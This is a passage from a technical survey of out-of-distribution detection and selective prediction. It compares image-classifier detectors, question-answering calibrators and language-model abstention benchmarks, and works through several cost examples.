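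The labels were more useful as training data. In another PACS experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 393 labels per stream both to choose between versions and to train a correction to the classifier's outputs. Accuracy rose from 59.68% with the fixed adaptation to 72.64%. Only about 71 of the labels were used to choose between versions, and those were also used for training. A team that can obtain a few hundred target labels may therefore gain far more from supervised adaptation than from choosing carefully between methods that use no labels.

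## Photographs in new styles: detectors that reject correct predictions

A classifier trained on ImageNet can often label a blurred photograph correctly, and sometimes a sketch. Researchers test this with corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2), 50 sketches of each of the 1,000 classes (ImageNet-Sketch), and paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes (ImageNet-R). All four datasets show known classes, so they are examples of background shift. As with text, researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such inputs, and a detector that does well under one definition of out-of-distribution can do badly under another.

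### Rival definitions of what to flag

Under one framework, named after the 2020 detection method Generalized ODIN, a detector should flag every shifted image, even one of a known class. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) object in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. They want a detector to flag only images of new classes and accept images of known classes in any style.

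Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should be "model-specific", flagging the inputs that its classifier labels wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already proposed the same target in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They called it "out-of-model-scope detection", where a model's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly.

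| Image | Flag every shift | Flag new classes | Flag this model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, right label | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Sketch of a known class, right label | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Sketch of a known class, wrong label | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Photograph of a new class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

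Averly and Chao show that flagging every shift and full-spectrum detection are both special cases of their target, flagging the classifier's errors. If the classifier is right on every ordinary photograph and wrong on every sketch, flagging errors is the same as flagging every shift. If it is instead right on every image of a known class, its only errors are on new classes, and flagging errors is the same as full-spectrum detection.

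Real classifiers label some shifted images correctly and others incorrectly. The standard ResNet-50 that Averly and Chao tested was right on 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, 72.4% of ImageNetV2 images and 24.1% of sketches. A perfect detector of shifts would reject every ImageNetV2 image, including the 724 per 1,000 that the classifier got right. Because the sketches show classes the model already knows, a perfect detector of new classes would accept them all, including 759 wrong answers per 1,000.

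As with the dim photographs in the food app, rejecting a whole group of images is worthwhile only if its error rate is above c, the penalty for an abstention relative to an error. Accepting every ordinary photograph and rejecting every shifted one therefore makes sense only if c lies between the two error rates. For ResNet-50, c must be between 0.239 and 0.759 on sketches, but between 0.239 and 0.276 on ImageNetV2. This range is as wide as the accuracy drop, so when accuracy doesn't drop, no value of c justifies accepting every ordinary photograph and rejecting every shifted one.

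### Familiar classes that look newer than new ones

Yang, Zhou and Liu tested detectors on a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. The new classes included letters from notMNIST, which have a similar visual style. The classifier's maximum softmax probability separated these letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 88.8%. The researchers then added handwritten digits from USPS and the house-number photographs from SVHN to the images that a detector should accept. The AUROC fell to 32.5%. A value below 50% means that the classifier was usually less confident about a digit than about a letter.

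A detector could also pass the original test using style alone. A score based only on the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer responses, which mostly capture visual style, had an AUROC of 99.8% on notMNIST.

Yang, Zhou and Liu therefore propose a score called SEM, which tries to remove the contribution of style:

SEM = log p(x) − log p(xₙ).

Here p(x) is the density of the network's final features, which contain both content and style, and p(xₙ) is the density of the first-layer statistics. If content and style are independent, as Arora, Huang and He assumed for text, the subtraction leaves only the density of the content. SEM's AUROC on notMNIST was 96.7%, even with USPS and SVHN images counted as acceptable.

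Removing style can make detection worse when new classes also look very different from the source. In the original test, without USPS or SVHN, SEM scored 77.3% on pictures of textures, compared with 99.3% for softmax.

Full-spectrum scoring also has the more basic problem that it can reward detectors for accepting wrong predictions. SVHN made up 57% of the images that detectors were supposed to accept. In the Tent experiments, a classifier trained on MNIST mislabelled 71.3% of SVHN images. If Yang, Zhou and Liu's classifier did about as badly, it mislabelled thousands of the images that detectors were supposed to accept.

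*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on ImageNet as part of a benchmark of 40 methods. It first tested how well detectors separated new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs, then added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 to the set that detectors should accept. On the harder new classes, most detectors lost more than 10 points. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which groups classes into a hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

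These falls understate the difficulty, because almost half of the acceptable images were still ordinary photographs. AUROC averages over the acceptable images, so softmax must have scored only about 47% on the shifted ones alone. It was slightly worse than guessing at distinguishing shifted images of known classes from ordinary-looking images of new classes.

The OpenOOD researchers argue that a person would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that flagging it can discard a correct answer. But ResNet-50's accuracy on the whole acceptable set fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when they added the shifted images, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. Many of the flags that lowered the full-spectrum score would therefore have caught errors.

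### ImageNet-OOD: style affects detectors more than new classes do

Images of new classes often come from a different source than the training data, so a detector may respond to differences in how the images were collected. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set that reduces this problem. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes were drawn. The test set leaves out classes that overlap with known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". It also leaves out classes that people would struggle to tell apart, such as the viola and the violin. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

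They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for softmax and ViM, a later method that combines the network's raw class scores with its internal features. Each row compares a set of known classes with ImageNet-OOD. In the "errors" columns, the detector should flag misclassified images of known classes as well as all images of new classes.

| Known classes shown as | New classes, softmax | New classes, ViM | Errors, softmax | Errors, ViM |
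|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.8 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5 | 46.4 | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-R renditions | 48.0 | 35.9 | 76.1 | 67.1 |
| Sketches | 46.4 | 31.8 | 76.8 | 64.7 |

Softmax is close to chance at separating new classes from renditions or sketches of known ones, consistent with OpenOOD's estimate of 47%. ViM is well below chance. Both are much better at identifying the classifier's errors, using the same images and scores.

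A detector might flag ImageNet-R more readily because its images differ more from ImageNet. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky checked this by measuring each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD each into 100 groups by distance. ViM and two other recent detectors, Energy and ReAct, still scored higher on ImageNet-R than on the new classes in ImageNet-OOD at similar distances.

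They also give the example of a correctly labelled photograph of an ostrich. Zooming in reduced the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%, and the predicted label stayed the same. But ViM ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD, and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%.

Another test used untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing that could make an image familiar or unfamiliar, so a detector should score about 50% on any collection. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they ranked blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Those rankings could only come from the images and the structure of the network.

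The choice of new classes can also exaggerate progress. A method called ASH-B beat softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a common test set from another source, but was 0.3 points worse than softmax on ImageNet-OOD.

A detector can score higher on a test of finding new classes by becoming worse at finding errors. Max-Logit, which uses the largest raw class score before the softmax step, scored 0.7 points higher than softmax at separating new classes from ordinary photographs, but 2.8 points lower at finding errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the difference to ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Max-Logit ranked these as more familiar than softmax did, while the two methods ranked new classes almost identically. When a detector accepts a mislabelled photograph, the new-class test counts it as correct because the photograph's class is known.

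### What a perfect detector would miss

Better detectors would not remove this conflict between targets. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using each image's true dataset of origin, then measured how well it caught the classifier's errors. They paired each of three source datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with three sets of new classes, three background shifts and three kinds of adversarial attack, and tested two networks on each pairing, for 54 scenarios in all.

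On new classes, the perfect detector rejected only images that the classifier got wrong. But it also accepted every familiar image, including those the classifier got wrong, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these scenarios. It missed a larger share on background shifts and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier got right. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a very good score at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false sense of safety.

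One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. A ResNet-34 labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images of each kind and rejects only the brightened ones. It stops 196 errors but discards 804 correct answers, and it still lets through 63 errors on the original images. Its precision at catching errors is 19.6%, which is the classifier's error rate on the brightened images. A perfect detector of shifts therefore becomes less precise at catching errors as the classifier generalises better.

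A detector's recall of classifier errors depends on how common images from new classes are. In a stream where only 1% of images belong to new classes and the classifier errs on 6.3% of the rest, a perfect detector of new classes catches 14% of all errors. This problem doesn't show up in a benchmark with similar numbers of images from familiar and new classes, because most of the errors there come from the new classes.

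Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios. The rankings depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of errors, but not of unfamiliar inputs. The tests used small images, and for most detectors the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, so these detectors would probably do worse in practice. But the limits on a perfect detector don't depend on a threshold.

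For detectors that learn the boundary of "safe" inputs from the classifier's training set, they suggest leaving out the training images that the classifier gets wrong. On a version of Outside-the-Box, one such detector, this raised average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with little effect on precision.

### Does a more accurate classifier make detection easier?

Averly and Chao report that errors on shifted images are generally easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate on those images. They tested six ImageNet classifiers with five detectors and set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of correctly labelled ordinary photographs. They scored the detectors on shifted images by F1, which here combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts.

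The table gives their results for softmax on ImageNet-R. The fourth column is the F1 of a system that accepts everything, calculated from accuracy a as 2a / (1 + a).

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, softmax | F1, accept everything | Right answers accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 85.8 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 86.2 | 33.6 |
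| ResNet-50, newer training | 42.8 | 75.4 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 30.3 |
| ViT-B-16 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 61.1 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 93.9 | 61.7 |

F1 rises with accuracy in every row, but it would also rise if the detector did nothing, so the last two columns are better evidence. Among the first five classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, softmax accepted a smaller share of errors from the more accurate ones, and only 19.0% from ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. CLIP, which was trained on a much more diverse collection of images, is the most accurate on ImageNet-R, yet softmax accepted 61.7% of its errors.

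The pattern is weak on sketches even without CLIP. Accuracy rose from 20.2% with ResNet-18 to 24.1% with ResNet-50 and 28.5% with ResNet-152, but softmax accepted a similar share of their errors (34.2%, 34.1% and 35.7%). The claim that robust classifiers make errors easier to detect therefore holds better for ImageNet-R than for shifted images in general.

A classifier whose errors are harder to detect may still be the better choice. Out of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, CLIP with its threshold would give 569 right answers and 243 wrong ones, and reject 188 images. The vision transformer would give 356 right answers and 106 wrong ones, and reject 537. CLIP makes 137 more errors but rejects 349 fewer images, so it is the better choice if c, which measures how bad a rejection is relative to an error, is above about 0.39.

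A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well softmax detected new classes. Across Averly and Chao's eight collections of new classes, softmax accepted an average of 50.2% of the images with ResNet-18 and 49.5% with ViT-B-16, although ViT-B-16 was 11.3 points more accurate on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 with newer training was nearly as accurate as ViT-B-16, but softmax accepted 57.0% of the images with it. Its training included label smoothing, which discourages fully confident predictions. Averly and Chao suspect that some of the newer training techniques worsen overconfidence.

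Similarly, two transformers in the OpenOOD results were about 5 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but had no clear advantage in detecting new classes. ASH and ReAct, the best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that researchers had designed most of these detectors for convolutional networks.

Some changes to training improve both accuracy and detection. AugMix, which trains a classifier on altered versions of its images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. With the ASH detector, it also raised the AUROC on hard new classes from 78.2% to 82.2%. A classifier built on DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, labelled ImageNet more accurately than an ordinary supervised classifier of the same design and did better on every detection test. Detection may depend more on how a classifier learned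 its features than on its accuracy.

The threshold can matter as much as the classifier. Detection researchers usually set it to accept 95% of all ordinary photographs. Averly and Chao's threshold is stricter because it need only accept 95% of those the classifier labels correctly. With ResNet-50 and softmax, the detector then wrongly accepted 48.8% of images from Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of 71.6%. The stricter threshold rejects about 13% of ordinary photographs instead of 5%, but the classifier had mislabelled about 70% of those rejected. Softmax's poor reputation as a detector therefore comes partly from requiring it to accept photographs that the classifier mislabels.

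### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than thresholds and benchmarks, because neither a classifier's uncertainty nor its features show whether an input came from the training distribution. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its known classes apart. Its uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label to choose, and its features show whether an input resembles the training data in the respects it learned to represent.

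A ResNet-18 was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. Its task did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

A larger network trained on more classes might learn enough features to avoid this. Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers by training a simple linear "oracle" on their features for examples of both known and new classes. The oracle still could not cleanly separate known from new classes on difficult datasets such as ImageNet-OOD, so the features lacked some of the information a linear rule would need to recognise a new class.

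Even when the features contain the information a detector needs, the detector may not use the right parts of them. Li and colleagues used examples of the new classes to select the most useful directions in the features, which improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection did not transfer to others. With one transformer, those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. To use this method, a team would therefore need to know in advance which new classes to expect.

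Work by Averly and Chao and by Guérin and colleagues suggests a reply, though both predate this argument. If the aim is to catch errors, it doesn't matter whether an input came from the training distribution. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags a familiar but ambiguous photograph. With that aim, though, flagging it may be right, because the classifier has a high chance of being wrong. Uncertainty about the label is close to the quantity that Chow's rule requires.

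The reply works less well for detectors based on distance. They can reject a correctly labelled sketch because it lies far from the training photographs, and accept a mislabelled photograph because it lies close to them. In Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests against ImageNet-OOD, a detector that measured distance to the nearest training images scored between 47.2% and 55.0% at finding errors, while softmax scored between 76.1% and 86.9%.

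Confident mistakes on new classes remain a problem under either aim. If a classifier trained without dogs confidently labels a dog "cat", the image belongs to a new class and the prediction is wrong. Treating the task as error detection doesn't give the classifier the features it lacks. Such mistakes can be common: with ResNet-50, softmax accepted roughly 49% of new-class images even at Averly and Chao's stricter threshold.

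Some teams also need to find new classes so that they can extend their classifier, not just to avoid errors. They have to separate misclassified sketches of existing classes, which can serve as training examples, from objects that need a new label. An error detector treats the two alike. The errors it has to detect also change whenever a team adapts the classifier, because the new model may correctly classify sketches that the old one got wrong. The team would then have to measure the detector's performance again, even if the incoming images had not changed.

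## Question answering: abstaining on likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Selective prediction lets a question-answering system withhold doubtful answers without refusing every question from an unfamiliar domain. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this on a system that answers questions by selecting a few words from a passage.

The system was a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly. On five other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 18% to 48% and averaged 38.9%. Because accuracy dropped so much, a detector of unfamiliar questions is much more likely to be useful here than it was with film reviews. In each test, half the questions came from SQuAD and half from one of the other datasets, with no label showing which dataset each came from.

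### Predicting whether an answer is right

The simplest way to abstain is to withhold answers whose softmax confidence falls below a threshold. But at a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on other datasets. A threshold that suits SQuAD therefore lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues corrected for this with a calibrator, a second classifier that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. Theirs is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They built it in four steps:

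1. They took 2,000 SQuAD questions that the model had not trained on, and 2,000 questions from one other dataset, the auxiliary dataset.
2. They ran the model on all 4,000 and marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They trained the forest to predict those marks from the seven numbers, keeping a fifth of the questions aside to tune its settings.
4. In the test, the system answered a question only if the forest's estimated chance of a right answer exceeded a threshold.

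The unfamiliar half of the test data came from a separate dataset, the target, which the calibrator had not trained on. Five datasets give twenty pairs of auxiliary and target, and the results below are averages over all twenty.

### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

A risk-coverage curve shows how many answers a system must withhold to become more accurate. It plots the error rate among the answers given (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage) as the confidence threshold falls, admitting one more answer at a time. If four answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the third is wrong, the error rate is 0% at coverages of 25% and 50%, 33% at 75%, and 25% at 100%. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

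| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9 | 14.3 | 24.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 | 19.3 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and auxiliary data | 56.1 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| Perfect knowledge of errors | 74.9 | 66.6 | 9.6 |

The detector did worst, and the comparison is unusually well controlled. The detector was the same kind of forest with the same seven inputs and the same kind of training data, but Kamath and colleagues trained it to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. That training doesn't teach it to accept the 39% of unfamiliar questions that the model gets right, or to reject the 19% of SQuAD questions that the model gets wrong.

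The calibrator gets some information about the domain from passage length, which varies a lot between datasets. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Without the model's probabilities, it fell to 24.6%. Unfamiliarity helps predict errors here, but only weakly on its own.

Most of the calibrator's advantage over softmax came from familiar questions. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 mixed questions, the calibrator answered about 379 from SQuAD, compared with 297 for softmax, and both answered a little over 180 of the unfamiliar ones. Because softmax was too confident on unfamiliar questions, its threshold had to be high enough to exclude many SQuAD answers that were probably right. When all the questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage. Softmax confidence may therefore be good enough for a classifier whose confidence stays equally reliable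 after the shift.

All these figures probably understate the system's accuracy. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident TriviaQA answers that automatic marking had counted as errors, and found that 62% were acceptable.

### Three policies for the same thousand questions

Suppose the system receives 500 SQuAD questions and 500 unfamiliar ones. It could answer everything, reject all the unfamiliar questions, or abstain when the calibrator's confidence is lowest. The second policy uses a hypothetical perfect detector, which is much better than the real one. As before, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c.

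| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost at c = 0.2 | Cost at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 599 | 401 | 0 | 401 | 401 |
| Reject the unfamiliar domain | 405 | 95 | 500 | 195 | 345 |
| Abstain on low confidence, 80% accuracy | 449 | 112 | 439 | 200 | 332 |
| Abstain on low confidence, 90% accuracy | 265 | 29 | 706 | 171 | 382 |

Rejecting the domain is far better than answering every question, because the model is wrong on 61% of the unfamiliar ones. It is also slightly better than using the calibrator with the wrong threshold. At c = 0.2, the looser threshold gives a loss of 200, the same as abstaining on every question, because its 20% error rate is exactly the break-even point. The stricter threshold reduces the loss to 171. At c = 0.5, the looser threshold is best.

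A domain detector can only reject the unfamiliar questions or accept them. Accuracy on the rest stays at 81%, so an operator who needs 90% cannot reach that with a domain detector.

The comparison changes if the model generalises well. If it were also right on 81% of the unfamiliar questions, answering everything would give a total penalty of about 190 at either value of c. Rejecting the unfamiliar half would raise the penalty to 195 or 345, depending on c, without improving accuracy on the answered questions.

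### Using the extra data to adapt instead

Kamath and colleagues also tried training the question-answering model itself on the 2,000 auxiliary questions and abstaining based on its softmax confidence. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.1% for the calibrator. Training on one unfamiliar dataset did little to improve accuracy on most of the others.

The result reversed when the extra questions came from the target. Training the model on them gave an area under the curve of 16.4, compared with 17.9 for a calibrator. Training on 2,000 target questions raised accuracy from 18.0% to 59.8% on SearchQA, but by only 2 points on TriviaQA. A team that can label questions from the target should probably adapt the model first, while a team that has only examples of some other shift will do better training a calibrator on them.

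The auxiliary data also have to resemble the target in some way. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other the most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining several facts.

### The ratio of right to wrong

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask what the best possible rule for abstaining would look like under covariate shift. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and p_w(x) the density of those it labels wrongly. The best rule accepts an input when

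p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ,

where the threshold γ determines coverage. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong".

The proof compares this rule with any other rule that rejects the same share of correct predictions. Where the two differ, the other rule accepts some inputs with a ratio below γ and rejects some with a ratio above it. These two groups contain equal shares of the correct predictions, but the group with lower ratios has more wrong predictions for each correct one, so the other rule accepts more errors.

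Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the probability q(x) that a prediction is right. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a,

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = [p_c(x) / p_w(x)] × [a / (1 − a)].

With an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 2, the odds of being right are 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, so q is 89%. A higher ratio always means a higher q, so the rule ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. Softmax confidence is already optimal if it equals q. Heng and Soh's practical contribution is a way to estimate the ratio when confidence is unreliable.

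One of their scores, Δ-KNN, adapts a common OOD detector that rejects inputs far from their nearest training examples. Δ-KNN measures an input's distance u to nearby training examples that the classifier labelled correctly, and its distance v to nearby ones that it labelled wrongly. The score is log v − log u. Suppose a photograph has u = 2 and v = 4, while a sketch has u = 10 and v = 20. Both score log 2, or 0.69, although the sketch is five times as far from the training data and the ordinary detector would reject it first.

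Δ-MDS makes the same change to the Mahalanobis distance. Heng and Soh also combine these scores with RLog, an earlier measure of the gap between the two highest raw class scores. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, for a version of CLIP, EVA (a large classifier trained on ImageNet labels) and a small language model that classifies Amazon reviews. The image results are averages over ordinary ImageNet and three test sets that mix it with new photographs, sketches or severe corruptions.

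| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 11.5 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 13.1 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| RLog | 7.4 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.3 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 6.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Δ-MDS with RLog | 6.5 | 3.9 | 13.9 |

Comparing examples the classifier got right with those it got wrong nearly halved the area for nearest-neighbour distance on CLIP. On reviews, plain distance was much worse than softmax, and the new scores only matched softmax. The best combination, Δ-MDS with softmax, reached 13.6, a gain of 0.3 points. On this evidence, a team with a text classifier has little reason to replace softmax.

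RLog alone gives most of the improvement on images and needs no labelled examples. Δ-KNN needs a record of which training examples the classifier gets wrong, but with only 1% of the labelled ImageNet data, the combined score still slightly beat RLog on ordinary ImageNet.

The proof of optimality is a weaker guarantee than it seems. It assumes that p_c and p_w cover all the inputs the classifier will meet, including shifted ones, but Heng and Soh estimate them from training data, and a shift could change where the errors fall. The measured results are therefore better evidence for the method than the lemma is.

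### Questions that have no answer

Large language models can abstain by saying that they don't know or by asking for more information. Research on this covers two problems: answerable questions that a model is likely to get wrong, as in Kamath and colleagues' tests, and questions that have no definite answer. An unanswerable question resembles an image from a new class, because every direct answer is wrong.

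Skill at predicting a model's errors does not carry over to identifying unanswerable questions, or the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues also trained their model on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the calibrator's area under the curve barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.4. When they used the calibrator to identify unanswerable questions, it scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for a baseline that always gives the most common response.

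Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. The questions fall into six groups: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A typical example gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, but omits the dog's weight.

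The models recognised famous unsolved questions almost perfectly, but they hardly ever abstained on one medical dataset with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, with two reasoning models abstaining correctly 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, although one of them became more accurate on answerable questions. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer.

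Those two pairs are a small sample, and the models are now old, but more recent results are similar. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots, including some that the robot could not or should not carry out as given. On this benchmark, more reasoning effort made models in the GPT 5.4 family abstain less. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that reasoning training increases expressions of uncertainty, but that these are often unrelated or negatively related to whether the answer is right.

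The reward used in training is a likely cause of the decline. If a correct answer earns a point while an error and an abstention both earn nothing, guessing is never worse than abstaining. This reward sets c to 1 in the cost model. Reinforcement learning can also reward abstention directly. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both improved during training, so the decline is not an unavoidable effect of reasoning.

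Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

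Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is available. That is too harsh if the model doesn't know the answer, since abstaining is then better than guessing wrongly. Astra had the highest overall score despite abstaining the most. But removing the right answer had little effect on abstention, which suggests that most abstentions reflected general caution about these questions rather than a judgement that every option was wrong.

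### Confidence in an unfamiliar domain

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied the calibrator idea to a current type of model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B. They left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers, using 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. They then set the threshold for two penalties, equivalent to c = 0.35 and c = 0.15.

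On new TriviaQA questions, the trained selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with the original model's calibrated confidence, and the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the selector still ranked answers better, with the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rising from 65% to 79%. But the system would have done better there by never answering, because it was wrong on 45.7% of the questions it answered, and at c = 0.35 answering beats constant abstention only when the error rate is below 35%.

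The ranking transferred to the new dataset better than the threshold did. A score that corresponds to an estimated 80% chance of being right on TriviaQA may correspond to a much lower chance on another dataset, even if the selector still ranks the answers well. A modest set of labelled questions from the new dataset could correct the threshold without retraining the selector. Marking also accounted for some of the shortfall. After people reviewed a sample of the answers, the estimated loss on NQ-Open shrank by two-thirds and was no longer clearly different from zero.

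Formal guarantees can also fail after a shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that measures errors on a set of labelled questions, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the loosest threshold that meets a target error rate. The bound holds with high probability for new questions of the same kind, but it may fail after a shift because the labelled questions no longer represent the ones that users ask.

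If accuracy falls far enough, no confidence threshold helps. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names, such as those of companies, in financial text. On familiar text, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. Under a mild shift, abstention cut it from 58.8% to about 15–25%, but only when the models answered few sentences. Under a severe shift, about 95% of sentences contained an error and no measure of confidence separated out a usefully large group of correct ones, so only more suitable training data would help.

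### Better answers or better abstention?

Developers can also train a language model to decide for itself when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with filtering a model's answers afterwards. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the filter until both systems answered the same share of questions, C. The error rate among the answers is then

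r₀/C − G − [(1 − C)/C] × D,

where r₀ is the original model's error rate, D is the share of abstentions that prevented an error, and G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 20 answers, 17 of them wrong. The system then answers the other 80 questions with 23 errors, an error rate of 28.8%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the rate falls to 23.8%, although the system is no better at choosing when to abstain.

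This second effect explains most of the advantage of abstention training. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions prevented an error. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the original model's word probabilities, and 84.6% for one that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed. TruthRL still made fewer errors because it had learned to answer better.

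They therefore trained models only for accuracy and filtered the answers afterwards. With a filter based on the model's internal states, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, though TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. Operators can change this system's coverage by moving a threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards.

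Adaptation and abstention therefore work well together here, as long as the team fits the filter after adapting the model. Training for accuracy often improved the model's answers but made its confidence a worse guide to its errors. Refitting the filter on the trained model largely fixed this problem.

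## Mixed traffic: new styles and new classes at once

A deployed classifier often receives known classes in a new style together with classes it has never seen. The food app, for example, gets dim photographs of lasagne, selfies, and dishes that aren't on its list of a hundred. The team has to use the same unlabelled stream both to improve the classifier and to reject new classes.

A classifier that recognises lasagne accurately in poor light can still mislabel a dish that was not in its training data. It recognises the lasagne by features that remain visible in poor light, such as layers and melted cheese. Moussaka has those features too, so a classifier that was not trained on moussaka may confidently call it lasagne.

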